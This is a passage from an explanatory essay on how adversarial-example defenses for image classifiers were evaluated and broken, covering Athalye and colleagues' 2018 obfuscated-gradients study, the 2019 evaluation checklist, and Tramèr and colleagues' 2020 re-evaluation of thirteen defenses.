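Cihang Xie and colleagues had added a randomization layer in front of an unmodified ImageNet classifier. The layer enlarges the 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives about 12,500 possible patterns. They had considered attackers who knew about the layer. Their strongest test optimized an image against a small fixed set of patterns, and the classifier still recognized 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge.

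An attacker can get a usable estimate of the average gradient over all 12,500 patterns by sampling a few at random at each step. Drawing new patterns each time keeps the image from overfitting to any particular set, as it had in the designers' own test. With EOT, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0% at ε = 0.031, and every image reached its target class, even under the ten-out-of-ten rule.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients, and reparameterization

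The last form appears when a defense runs a long computation on the input before classifying it, feeding the result of each step into the next. This loop amounts to an extremely deep network, and its gradient is a product of very many factors. A thousand factors of 0.9 multiply to about $10^{-46}$, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, while a thousand factors of 1.1 multiply to about $10^{41}$.

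PixelDefend, by Yang Song and colleagues at Stanford, is based on the theory that adversarial examples are improbable images. It uses a generative model, which assigns probabilities to images pixel by pixel, to search within a small distance of the input for the most probable image it can find. The ordinary classifier then labels that image. The designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. They considered an attack through the whole pipeline impractical because the gradients vanish and take a lot of computation.

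In principle, the attacker can go around the loop. Call the loop $g$, and suppose there is a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop leaves alone, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for all $z$. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$ and searches over $z$. Then

$$f(g(x)) = f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)),$$

and the long computation has disappeared from the gradient. This is reparameterization. For a defense that moves every input onto some set of "natural" images, the obvious choice for $h$ is a function that produces only images from that set.

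Reparameterization did not break either of the two defenses in this group. BPDA broke PixelDefend by replacing the purification step with the identity function on the backward pass, which works because the purified image stays close to the input. Under this attack, the accuracy of a classifier that scored 95% on clean images dropped to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

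Defense-GAN, by Pouya Samangouei and colleagues, seems well suited to the method. It uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator $G$ turns a short vector of random numbers $z$ into an image resembling the training data. To classify $x$, the defense runs many steps of gradient descent from several random starting points to search for the $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is closest to $x$, then classifies $G(z)$. The designers had not shown that it worked on CIFAR-10, so the test used MNIST.

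Athalye and colleagues first looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own images, by minimizing

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier makes a mistake. A perfect version of the defense would return such an image unchanged, and the classifier would get it wrong. The search succeeded for every test image. The average distortion was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier (both are $L_2$ distances divided by the number of pixels).

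The real Defense-GAN searches only approximately, so it often returns an image slightly different from its input, which the classifier labels correctly. The attack designed for a perfect Defense-GAN therefore failed against the real one. The researchers then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images at distortions of up to 0.0051, more than two and a half times the average needed to fool the undefended classifier.

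That left Defense-GAN with 55% accuracy and the verdict "partially broken", though the 55% is hard to count in the defense's favor. The idea behind Defense-GAN has 0% robustness, according to the paper's summary table, and whatever protection remains comes from errors in the search. In their ICML talk, the researchers challenged anyone interested to finish breaking Defense-GAN on MNIST.

### Five warning signs

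Several of these evaluations already contained evidence of a problem. Athalye and colleagues listed five symptoms of a masked gradient. Each involves comparing two attacks, where the one with more options should do at least as well as the other.

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack starts in the same place and can correct its course along the way, so it should find at least as many adversarial examples. If it finds fewer, it has probably become stuck in a local optimum.
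- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Thermometer encoding showed this symptom in its own paper, with 67% accuracy under transferred examples and 80% under the direct attack.
- An attack with no limit on distortion does not reach 100% success. Such an attacker could replace the picture of a dog with a picture of a truck, and no useful classifier should go on answering "dog". The designers of Defense-GAN had run an unbounded attack that fooled their weakest version 30% of the time and their strongest less than 5% of the time. The adaptive attack on LID was also unbounded, and it had never worked.
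- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Trying 100,000 random points within the budget is a very inefficient search, and anything it turns up was there for a working gradient attack to find.
- A larger budget does not bring more success. Every change that is legal at ε = 0.01 is also legal at ε = 0.03, so the success rate should never fall as the budget grows, and a much larger budget should raise it substantially.

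These checks are easy to run, and most require no insight into how the defense works. However, they can only raise suspicion, and a defense may pass all five and still have masked gradients. In an early version of the paper, the researchers listed four symptoms and wrote that every gradient-masking defense they knew of showed at least one. In the published version, they added the fifth, dropped that statement, and warned only that the list may not cover every case. The symptoms have remained useful. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found clear signs of gradient masking in the published evaluation of Sabre, a defense that a major security conference had accepted. The cause was a bug, and correcting one line of code reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

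### Why adversarial training held

Unlike the seven defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept roughly its published accuracy under the new attacks, at 47%. It is an ordinary network with unusual weights, and it has no filter, random draw or loop that could block a gradient. An attacker can therefore optimize against it normally, which makes the remaining accuracy stronger evidence of robustness. Mądry and colleagues had also trained the network against a strong attack and had already run all the tests on the list of warning signs.

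Athalye and colleagues also cautioned that adversarial training had proved difficult at ImageNet scale, and that training only on $L_\infty$ examples gives limited robustness to attacks that use another distance metric.

Cascade adversarial training, by Taesik Na and colleagues, was the other defense that held up. It generates iterative adversarial examples on a first model and adds them to the training data of a second, which otherwise trains on simpler one-step examples. The paper reported only 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015, where Mądry and colleagues' method keeps over 70%. This was the least impressive figure in the nine papers, and it was low because Na and colleagues had tested their defense properly, with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

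### Objections and answers

The defense authors disputed some points, and WIRED mentioned an academic debate over details, but the main finding met little public resistance. Bo Li, a coauthor of the LID paper, told the magazine that the attack had shown problems to take into account. Zachary Lipton, a coauthor of stochastic activation pruning, had not examined the analysis closely but found it plausible that attackers could evade every existing defense. Song declined to comment because the study was under review, and Google declined to discuss its own paper.

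Guo and colleagues' "Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" attributes part of its defenses' success to the attacker's lack of access to the random choices made at prediction time, which it calls "particularly crucial in developing strong defenses". EOT overcomes this because the attacker needs to know only the distribution of those choices. In private correspondence, Guo and colleagues also objected that image quilting might be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how the quilting works. Athalye and colleagues conceded in a footnote that this may be true. But keeping part of the defense secret changes the threat model, so the objection doesn't support the white-box claim.

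Athalye and colleagues prepared backup slides for the questions they expected at ICML, including whether they had implemented the defenses correctly. Their answer was that they had reproduced the original results against the original, weaker attacks before trying their own, and had shown their findings to the defenses' authors. They admitted that they could still be wrong, and pointed to their public code. Reproducing the published results is about the best check available for a rebuilt defense, since a faulty copy would probably fail to match them.

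Another slide addresses whether this is "just gradient masking", a problem researchers had known about for years. The answer given is no, because otherwise seven of nine accepted defenses would not have relied on it. This reply is weak, because the paper defines obfuscated gradients as a special case of gradient masking, and the defenses' designers could have relied on a known weakness without recognizing it in their own work. It is arguably more troubling that they did so after the warnings of 2016 and 2017.

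The remaining two questions concern combined defenses. Several papers had proposed defenses with more than one part, and the study usually broke the parts separately. The slides include this objection, along with the reply that stacking weak defenses rarely produces a strong one unless there is some argument that they cover each other's weaknesses. Four of the papers whose defenses were broken had also suggested adding adversarial training, but the researchers had not usually tested that combination. They reported results for two cases: adding thermometer encoding made adversarial training worse, and adding PixelDefend changed nothing. They gave no figures for random resizing or the input transformations combined with adversarial training, so the study refutes those two defenses only when used alone.

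### What the authors drew from it

In their slides, the researchers describe the evaluations as a serious effort and note that most of the papers devoted about half their space to evaluation. But the evaluations were the wrong kind. In most of machine learning, a researcher runs the model on a fixed test set and reports the accuracy, but no fixed set of inputs can represent an attacker who reacts to the defense. In the researchers' words, the purpose of an evaluation is "to FAIL to show the defense is WRONG".

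Athalye and colleagues therefore ask that every defense proposal include an attempt at an adaptive attack, which is one constructed after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. If the designer changes the defense in response to an attack, that attack is no longer adaptive and the evaluator must start again. They compare the final adaptive attack to held-out test data in ordinary machine learning, which loses its value once the designer has tuned the model on it.

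They also advise against limiting the attacker's computing time. A model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. An evaluator who tries several attacks should count an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. Two attacks might each fool the model on a different half of the test set. Reporting either attack alone gives 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image can fool the model on every image.

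A second talk at the same conference gave more detailed advice on running evaluations. The first talk's slides recommended that people who wanted to build defenses learn to break them first. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had said of ciphers that anyone can design one that they cannot break themselves. The same is true of defenses, and a researcher with no practice in attacking will learn very little from failing to break their own.

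## 2019: the guideline document and what it asks of an evaluation

The prize at ICML came with a second speaking slot, and Carlini used it to explain how to evaluate a defense. In the slides, Athalye and colleagues ask for a precise threat model, one specific defense with its code and models, and a thorough evaluation. Their one-sentence sample threat model says the defense should hold against an attacker with white-box knowledge when the $L_2$ change is below 5. Carlini then cautioned that everything done in the published papers he was about to discuss was standard practice, and spent the rest of the talk on their weaknesses.

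Carlini (2018) also published the advice on a web page, *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*. The page is dated 26 May 2018, but it describes the July talk in the past tense and he last changed it that December, so some of the text must be later than that date. Carlini explains adaptive attacks with a toy cipher. A designer encrypts messages by moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the attack moves each letter back 13 places. When the designer switches to 14 places, the old attack produces gibberish, so the new cipher has defeated every known attack. It is no more secure, because the attacker only has to change a number. After trying every rotation, the designer can turn to other ways of permuting the alphabet, about $4 \times 10^{26}$ of them, but none of those is secure either.

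He had a more practical reason too. More than 200 defense papers were online by then, and he estimated that well over half already stopped an attacker limited to existing methods, so another defense that did only this would add nothing. He also objected to a comparison he saw constantly, in which a new defense scores 90% against old attacks and an earlier one scores 10% against an attack built for it. Because the attacks differ, the 80-point gap doesn't show which defense is stronger.

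In February 2019 the web page grew into a paper with nine authors from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) combined a statement of principles with a checklist and a rationale for each item. The group included people who had broken earlier defenses and people who had designed them, such as Papernot, who had worked on defensive distillation, and Goodfellow, who had worked on thermometer encoding. Carlini then used a notice in capitals at the top of his web page to mark it as out of date and direct readers to the paper.

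### Why test, and against whom

Carlini and colleagues start with the reasons for wanting a robust model, because the reason affects what the evaluation has to cover. A company may face people who profit from fooling its spam filter or malware detector. An engineer may have no enemy at all and want to know the worst that chance could do. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure, while a deliberate search may go straight to it. A researcher may also treat robustness as a measure of how far machine perception is from human perception, since changes that barely trouble people can reduce an accurate classifier to guessing. A spam filter whose attackers cannot see the model calls for a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system in the worst case. (They concede that the much-repeated story of attackers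 altering road signs may have few real attackers behind it, for want of a financial motive.)

Whatever the motive, the designer needs a threat model, because without one nobody can test the claim properly. If a paper says only that a network is "robust", its authors can dismiss any successful attack as unfair. If they mean robust to any change in the input, a critic can refute the claim by replacing a picture of a dog with a picture of a truck.

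The paper gives two common ways to turn a threat model into a number. One fixes the budget and averages the worst loss an attacker can cause:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\varepsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

The other averages the smallest change that produces a mistake:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x'\in A_{x,y}} \mathcal{D}(x,x')\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance between two inputs and $A_{x,y}$ is the set of inputs that count as adversarial for $x$. PGD is designed to estimate the first quantity, and Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack the second. A researcher can estimate ordinary accuracy by taking the mean over a few thousand sampled images, but both of these formulas also require a search for each input. A poor search makes the defense look stronger than it is, because it finds too small a loss or too large a distance.

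Carlini and colleagues defend distance budgets, though they accept that real attackers rarely respect them and that robustness within a budget does not carry over to realistic threats. They argue that a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This is convincing for images, where the attacker can usually set the pixels, but weaker for malware. They note elsewhere that a malware attacker may have trouble working out which features the detector uses, let alone changing them at will.

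### Which secrets a defender may keep

A defense may keep a secret even in a white-box evaluation, just as a public cipher has a private key. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and that an attacker not be able to extract it by querying the system.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" accepts a secret in a defense only if it is easy to replace and cannot be extracted by querying the system. Randomness drawn afresh for every prediction meets both conditions, provided the attacker knows the distribution. A fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second. If an attacker who knows the weights computes scores of 4.0 and 1.0 for an image, and the protected system returns 4.3 and 0.6, subtraction reveals the vector, 0.3 and −0.4, after one query. The defense's algorithm fails the first condition because it is hard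 to replace, so it should not be kept secret, in line with Kerckhoffs' principle.

### The duty to attack one's own defense

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because it means that no attack within the threat model can succeed. A designer who has spent months getting a defense to work has a strong incentive to take a failed attack as evidence that it does. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool", and ask designers to switch entirely to attacking the defense once it is finished, by asking "what attack could possibly defeat this defense?"

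Running the best published attacks with their default settings is not enough to evaluate a defense, because other people tuned those settings on other defenses. The designer has to ask why this defense might stop an existing attack from working well, and then repair the attack or build a new one.

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of ten detectors had included an attacker unaware of the detector, to show that some detectors failed even against such an attacker. In the guideline document, they wished they had made this purpose explicit and discouraged anyone from citing the study to support such a weak threat model.

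Carlini and colleagues' remaining principle is that designers should release their source code and the exact model they evaluated, with a one-line script that runs the whole defense on one input. They ask for this because the researchers who broke the 2018 defenses had spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Designers tend to release code for fast batch testing, which is less useful to an outsider who wants to confirm a single result.

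### Three tiers of mistakes

The checklist has 25 items, most with several sub-points. Nine are listed under severe flaws, which can invalidate a robustness claim. The first of these is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. The other eight cover the threat model, adaptive attacks, release of code, accuracy on unaltered inputs, basic sanity tests, a curve of attack success against budget, a comparison of adaptive attacks with all others, and a full description of the attacks.

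Some of the guidelines are easy to follow but still matter, such as reporting accuracy on unaltered images. A classifier that answers "dog" to every image never changes its answer under attack, and only its accuracy on unaltered images reveals the problem. For a defense that rejects suspicious inputs, the student should plot how the rejection threshold affects both attacked and unaltered inputs.

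Another nine items cover common pitfalls that apply to many defenses but not all. Several deal with the choice of attacks. The basic iterative method, an older multi-step version of FGSM, is nearly identical to PGD apart from the random start, so running both adds little. Testing only with the attack used in training is dangerous, however strong that attack once was, because training tunes the model against it, which is how thermometer encoding had failed.

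Another pitfall is comparing a new defense with the figure an earlier defense paper reported, even after later attacks have lowered it. If a designer claimed 99% and somebody later brought it down to 80%, the comparison should use 80%. For a defense that claims general robustness, the list suggests tests outside the usual budgets, such as small rotations and shifts. An evaluator can try many of these without relying on gradients, which the defense might mask. These tests lose their value if the designer trains the defense on them.

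The last seven items are special cases. One is to check whether a mathematical proof of robustness is possible, though even a correct proof usually covers only a specified set of images and guarantees nothing about others. Another is to run both targeted and untargeted attacks. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10 in turn can succeed where a single untargeted run fails, even though the untargeted attack is easier in theory because any wrong label will do. Many untargeted attacks lower the score of the right class, while targeted ones raise the score of a wrong class.

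### Eight checks and how to read them

In most of the experimental items, the student changes one thing and checks whether the attack behaves as they already know a working attack should.

| Check | What the student does | Expected result | What a deviation reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the iterations | reruns the attack with twice as many steps | success rate stays put | the attack had not converged, so the reported accuracy is too high |
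| Unbounded attack | removes the limit on the change | every image succumbs | the attack is faulty or has no useful gradient |
| Gradient-free attack | attacks using only the model's outputs | fewer successes than with gradients | the gradient attack is missing adversarial examples |
| Transfer attack | builds examples on a similar model and submits them | fewer successes than the direct attack | the direct attack is weak, probably through gradient masking |
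| Fixed randomness | uses one random draw throughout | the attack succeeds | something other than randomness is stopping the attack |
| Removal of defense components | strips out the protective parts and keeps the supporting changes | the attack succeeds | a supporting change is breaking the attack |
| Random noise | tries 10,000 or more random changes per image | fewer successes than the white-box attack | the white-box attack is overlooking easy cases |
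| Trial of a new attack | runs it on a defense already known to be broken | the attack breaks it | the attack may be unable to break anything |

The doubling test replaced a recommended minimum number of steps. Carlini's 2018 slides recommend more than "100 (or 1000?)" steps, and his web page settled on at least 1,000. Carlini and colleagues still estimate that, at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, a white-box attack with steps of 1 on the 0–255 scale generally converges in under 100 or 1,000 iterations. But they also cite a case that needed a million. A student who doubles the count until the results stop changing doesn't have to know in advance how many iterations an attack needs.

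Doubling the number of steps reveals a weak attack only if the attack is still making progress. If the gradient is exactly zero, PGD fails on every image after 100 steps and after 200, so the defense passes this test. The unbounded attack exposes the problem because it still fails on every image, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

The useful result of an unbounded attack is the distance it needed. Suppose an attack that looks for the smallest change finds distances of 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4 for five images that the model classifies correctly when unaltered. Accuracy is then 60% at a budget of 1, 20% at 2 and zero at 2.5. One run gives the student the whole curve of accuracy against budget. PGD maximizes the loss at a fixed budget, so it needs a new run for each point on the curve or a binary search for each image.

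Some values on a curve of accuracy against perturbation size are impossible. On MNIST, the median $L_2$ distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, so a reported median robustness of 9 or more must be wrong. With an $L_\infty$ budget of half the pixel range, an attack can turn any image uniform grey, so a ten-class model can do no better than about 10% accuracy. With no limit on the change, accuracy should reach 0%.

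Gradient-free attacks need more care than the table suggests. Several, such as ZOO, estimate the gradient numerically from the model's confidence on nearby images. If a filter rounds pixel values, two nearby images may produce identical outputs, and the estimated gradient is zero, like the true one. These attacks also fail against a model that reports only its top label. The boundary attack needs only that label, which it uses to move along the border between two classes, but it takes many more queries. Carlini and colleagues warn that randomized models defeated most gradient-free attacks of the time, so a failed gradient-free attack on such a model is poor evidence of robustness.

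The success of a transfer attack depends on the choice of substitute model. "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" recommends a substitute as close as possible to the defended model, trained on the same data, and ideally the same network without its defense. The adversarial examples should fool the substitute with high confidence, because borderline ones may not fool the defended model. An adversarially trained substitute also works well, and examples that fool several substitutes transfer even better.

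With a randomized defense, the student begins with the randomness switched off. If the attack fails against a single fixed draw, something other than the randomness is causing the failure, and averaging over more draws will not help. Once the attack succeeds, the student can bring the randomness back gradually and watch the success rate fall. It then makes sense to work on EOT.

Designers often combine changes meant to protect a model with changes meant to repair side effects, such as a loss of accuracy. Removing components separates the two. If the model still resists attack after the student removes everything meant to protect it, the apparent robustness comes from a part that nobody thought of as a defense.

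Carlini and colleagues suggest similarly testing any constant that supposedly controls the strength of the defense, by turning it down and confirming that the model becomes vulnerable. Defensive distillation would have passed this test, because JSMA did succeed more often at lower temperatures, but a transfer attack would have shown that the defense was still vulnerable.

The last row is meant to catch attacks that could not work on any defense. The designers of the LID detector could have found out whether their unsuccessful adaptive attack was capable of succeeding by first trying it on a detector with a deliberate weakness.

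### Counting image by image

The 2018 study had already advised evaluators to count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Carlini and colleagues put the rule into a formula. Let $f(a(x))$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. The figure to report is

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} f(a(x)), \qquad\text{not}\qquad \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in\mathcal{X}} f(a(x)).$$

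Suppose the model classifies ten unaltered images correctly. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 6, and attack B on images 5 to 9.

| | Images 1–4 | Images 5–6 | Images 7–9 | Image 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | wrong | wrong | right | right | 40% |
| Attack B | right | wrong | wrong | right | 50% |
| Worse result for each image | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 10% |

The stronger attack alone leaves 40% accuracy, which is the expression on the right of the formula. The model still classifies only image 10 correctly under both attacks, so the per-image accuracy is 10%. Adding an attack can only lower the per-image accuracy or leave it unchanged, so it can never exceed the accuracy under the strongest single attack. In practice the gap is usually much smaller, and Carlini and colleagues say the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-image result.

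The same table can reveal a masked gradient that the averages hide. Suppose A is a white-box gradient attack and B uses no gradients. A fools the model on six images and B on five, so A does better overall, as expected. But B finds adversarial examples for images 7, 8 and 9, where A finds none. There should be very few such cases, and the student's next job is to find out what those three images have in common.

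Counting this way also settles comparisons in which defense A does better against one attack and defense B against another. The evaluator pools the attacks and compares the defenses' worst results, provided both claim the same threat model. Randomized defenses need some caution because repeated tries catch random errors as well as real weaknesses. If a model errs at random on 5% of its predictions, 20 tries will yield at least one error on about 64% of images even without an attack. The 2018 study's rule avoids this by requiring an image to fool the model in all ten runs.

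### "Neither necessary nor sufficient"

Carlini and colleagues wrote that the items on their list are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They thought a worthless defense could probably satisfy every item, and noted that some of the strongest known defenses, including adversarial training, did not satisfy them all. They asked readers not to use the list to judge whether an evaluation was good enough. They included each item because they knew of several flawed evaluations that it would have exposed.

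By that standard, the list does well on the 2018 papers. It would have flagged at least four of the seven broken defenses: thermometer encoding, stochastic activation pruning, Defense-GAN and LID. This is not very surprising, because several people who broke those defenses, or had their own broken, helped write the list. The 2018 papers show that the items detect old mistakes, but they can't show whether the items detect new ones.

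Carlini and colleagues say they published a checklist because principles last but are hard to act on. "Try to break your own defense" is correct advice, but a beginner won't know how to follow it. A checklist item such as "Double the iterations and see whether anything changes" gives them a specific test they can run in an afternoon.

I think the checklist format loses some of the emphasis on adaptive attacks, though. The 2018 web page lists attacking the specific defense as a prerequisite, before all the recommendations, and Carlini calls an evaluation that does everything else but omits it fundamentally flawed. The paper's section on principles keeps that emphasis, but in the checklist the adaptive attack is one of 25 items, next to a request for installation instructions.

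A teacher grading from the checklist can see in a minute whether a report contains an accuracy curve, but must understand the defense to judge whether the student found the right way to attack it. Asking students to write down in advance what result they expect from each check, and what would explain a different result, at least makes them think about the items they tick.

A slide from Carlini's 2019 talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* has a similar weakness. The talk repeats the 2018 advice almost slide for slide and adds material on random noise. Carlini shows the code for an ordinary test and makes it adversarial with one edit, replacing the test images `x_test` with `A(x_test, model)`. The line is accurate, but a student could easily take it as an instruction to import an attack from a library, when nearly all the work of an evaluation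 goes into choosing `A`.

A sound evaluation doesn't imply a strong defense, either. In the same talk Carlini, crediting the computer scientist David Evans, compared what different fields count as a break. Cryptographers aim for an attack success rate of $2^{-128}$ and consider a cipher broken at $2^{-127}$. For computer systems the corresponding figures are $2^{-32}$ and $2^{-20}$. In machine learning, attacks succeed about half the time against a respectable defense, and people call a defense broken when attacks succeed every time.

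### A living document with two changelog entries

Carlini and colleagues called the paper a living document. They expected the common mistakes to change and promised periodic updates through a public repository. The latest version on the preprint server went up on 20 February 2019, two days after the date printed on the paper. In June 2025 the repository's changelog still had only two entries, one for the initial version and one for an explanation of the author order. The entries are dated two days apart in 2018, evidently a slip for 2019.

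The source text in the repository contains advice, mostly about convergence, that is missing from both the preprint and the changelog. The new advice is to check that doubling the number of random restarts, say from 10 to 20, makes no difference, and to plot the attacker's loss along with the success rate. If the right class leads the next-highest class by 5 points after 100 steps and by 1 point after 200, the success curve is flat because no label has changed, but the attack is clearly making progress. The source text also adds an exception to the rule against counting the attacker's computing time, for a defense that can guarantee that attacks need a prohibitive amount of computation, such as $2^{30}$ gradient evaluations.

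The document was revised, and students who read only the preprint miss the changes. Its source text also uses an automatic date in the sentence that introduces "the most common evaluation flaws", so a copy compiled in 2026 would put a 2026 date on a list written early in the paper's history.

The advice on particular tools has aged most. The paper suggests PGD as the starting point for $L_\infty$ budgets, but by 2020 researchers had shown that PGD's fixed step size and usual loss function could both lead to serious overestimates of robustness. The paper does tell evaluators to vary the step size and adapt the loss, but it doesn't explain how. Its list of gradient-free attacks stops at 2018, and its remark about randomized models describes the attacks of that time. Its one sentence on text, which says that discrete inputs often make defenses harder to apply, is little help to a student who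 wants to test a chatbot.

The comparisons between attacks have lasted better, because they follow from what each attacker is allowed to do. The preference for gradient descent has also held up, and Carlini was still defending it in 2022.

Carlini and colleagues added in a footnote that outsiders should keep re-evaluating defenses even if every designer ran every recommended test. By their count, there was then one re-evaluation paper for every ten papers that proposed a defense.

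## 2020: thirteen defenses that had tried adaptive attacks and still failed

By 2020 most researchers who proposed a defense accepted that they should attack it themselves, with full knowledge of how it worked. To test whether this had made the published evaluations trustworthy, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-evaluated thirteen recent defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They got past all of them. Most were no more robust than a comparable model without the defense.

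The study covered only defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, so reviewers had already found them sound. When two defenses shared an idea or looked likely to fail for the same reason, the study included only one. All thirteen groups claimed white-box robustness for their defenses and supplied code, publicly or on request. Twelve groups confirmed the new results, and the other did not reply.

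This hand-picked sample suits a study of evaluation methods, but it can't show what share of all published defenses would fail. A NeurIPS reviewer of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) also pointed out that the study mostly left out defenses based on adversarial training, the approach that had held up best in 2018.

The table covers CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, unless it says otherwise. Percentages are robust accuracy unless marked.

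| Defense | What it does | Earlier result | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | keeps only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% with adversarial training | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | flags inputs whose scores shift under noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Generative classifiers | scores how well each class explains the image | above 0% even at 25/255 | 1% |
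| Sparse Fourier transform | compresses the image (MNIST, $L_0$) | over 75% with 55 pixels changed | fooled by a median of 14.8 pixels |
| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | trains with a different loss | 24% under a standard attack | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | combines many yes/no classifiers | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | trains several models to disagree | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
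| EMPIR | takes a vote among models of different numerical precision | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% |
| Temporal dependency | compares transcripts of part and all of a recording | unlimited attack often failed | always fooled, with distortion of 46 against 41 undefended |
| Mixup inference | blends the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% (42.5% without the defense) |
| ME-Net | drops random pixels and rebuilds the image | 35% | 15% |
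| Asymmetrical adversarial training | trains a detector for each class | 30% and 55% in its two versions | 11% and 37% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | checks stability under noise and distance to another class | own attack succeeded 32% of the time at 0.1 | under 1%, none detected |

### More adaptive attacks, built for other defenses

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. All three estimates come from small samples: the study of ten detectors for 2017, the study of nine ICLR papers for 2018, and their own study of thirteen defenses for 2020.

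The last figure is also generous. Tramèr and colleagues themselves report no adaptive attack in the papers on the sparse Fourier transform, the new training loss and error-correcting codes. They also report no explicit one in the EMPIR paper, although its code estimated gradients through the low-precision layers. The papers on k-Winners-Take-All and ensemble diversity relied mainly on standard attacks. A stricter count would be seven of thirteen, still a clear improvement on 2018.

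In several of these papers, though, the "adaptive" attack had already broken an earlier defense, and the authors had not asked what needed to change for the new one. By Athalye and colleagues' definition, an attack from 2017 isn't adaptive for a defense from 2019 unless the evaluator rebuilds it around that defense.

ME-Net's original evaluation used only one of the two techniques needed to break the defense. It reasonably used BPDA to get gradients past the step that rebuilds the image, but it ignored the random choice of which pixels to drop. Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the gradient over 40 random choices at every attack step, and accuracy fell from 35% to 15%. Both techniques had been in the literature since 2018.

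The original evaluation of mixup inference tried to account for the defense's randomness by running several attacks and averaging the finished images, but each attack was weak against the random blending. Averaging the gradients within each step instead reduced accuracy to 43.9%, almost the level of the same model without the defense.

Tramèr and colleagues suspect that papers like their own earlier ones were partly to blame. Those papers usually described the attack that worked, but not how the researchers came up with it or what they had tried first. A reader could learn BPDA from the 2018 study without learning how to decide whether a new defense requires it. The explanation is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence for it.

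### Simple attacks and six themes

Tramèr and colleagues kept all thirteen attacks as simple as they could, a principle they call a meta-theme. They began as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and added something only when the simpler version failed. Each final attack was simpler than the adaptive attack in the defense's original paper. When a simple attack fails, the cause is easier to find than in an attack with four loss terms, where any term could be at fault or the terms could conflict.

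"Turning a Weakness into a Strength" proposed a detector that accepts an image if the prediction stays stable under noise and a short attack can still push the image into another class. The paper's own adaptive attack was meant to pass both tests by optimizing four terms at once, including two without usable derivatives. Tramèr and colleagues first made an adversarial example that the model misclassified with high confidence. They then searched along the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passed both tests. Accuracy fell below 1%, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

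Six narrower themes recur across the evaluations. The first is to attack the whole defense, or something close to it, whenever it is differentiable. The sparse Fourier defense compresses an image before classifying it, and its original evaluation showed only that compression neutralized adversarial examples made for the classifier alone. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the compression as a differentiable layer and ran a 2016 attack on the full defense. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 for an undefended model.

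The second theme is to find the parts of a complicated defense that matter and attack those. The generative classifier scores each class by combining four terms. Three of the terms barely differed between classes, so attacking the fourth was enough to fool the classifier.

The third is to choose an objective that makes the attack easier. A good loss is often easier to write for one particular wrong class than for "any wrong class", so the evaluator can target each wrong class in turn and keep the best result. Against detectors, it helps to match the internal values of a real image from another class, because any statistic the detector computes from those values then looks normal.

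The next part covers the fourth theme, consistent loss functions. The fifth is to try different ways of optimizing the same loss, with enough steps and repetitions. The original evaluation of ensemble diversity used PGD with ten steps of ε/10. Those steps add up to ε, so an attack that started at a random point near one edge of the permitted region could not reach the opposite edge. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 250 steps cut it to 10%, and trying three times per image cut it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back toward the original, eliminated the remaining 7%.

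The last theme is that defenses that include adversarial training need a strong adaptive attack during training as well as testing. ME-Net with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy under attack, while the same network kept over 40% with adversarial training alone. ME-Net's training attack had probably been too weak to find the worst images, as had happened with thermometer encoding.

### Loss functions that are not consistent

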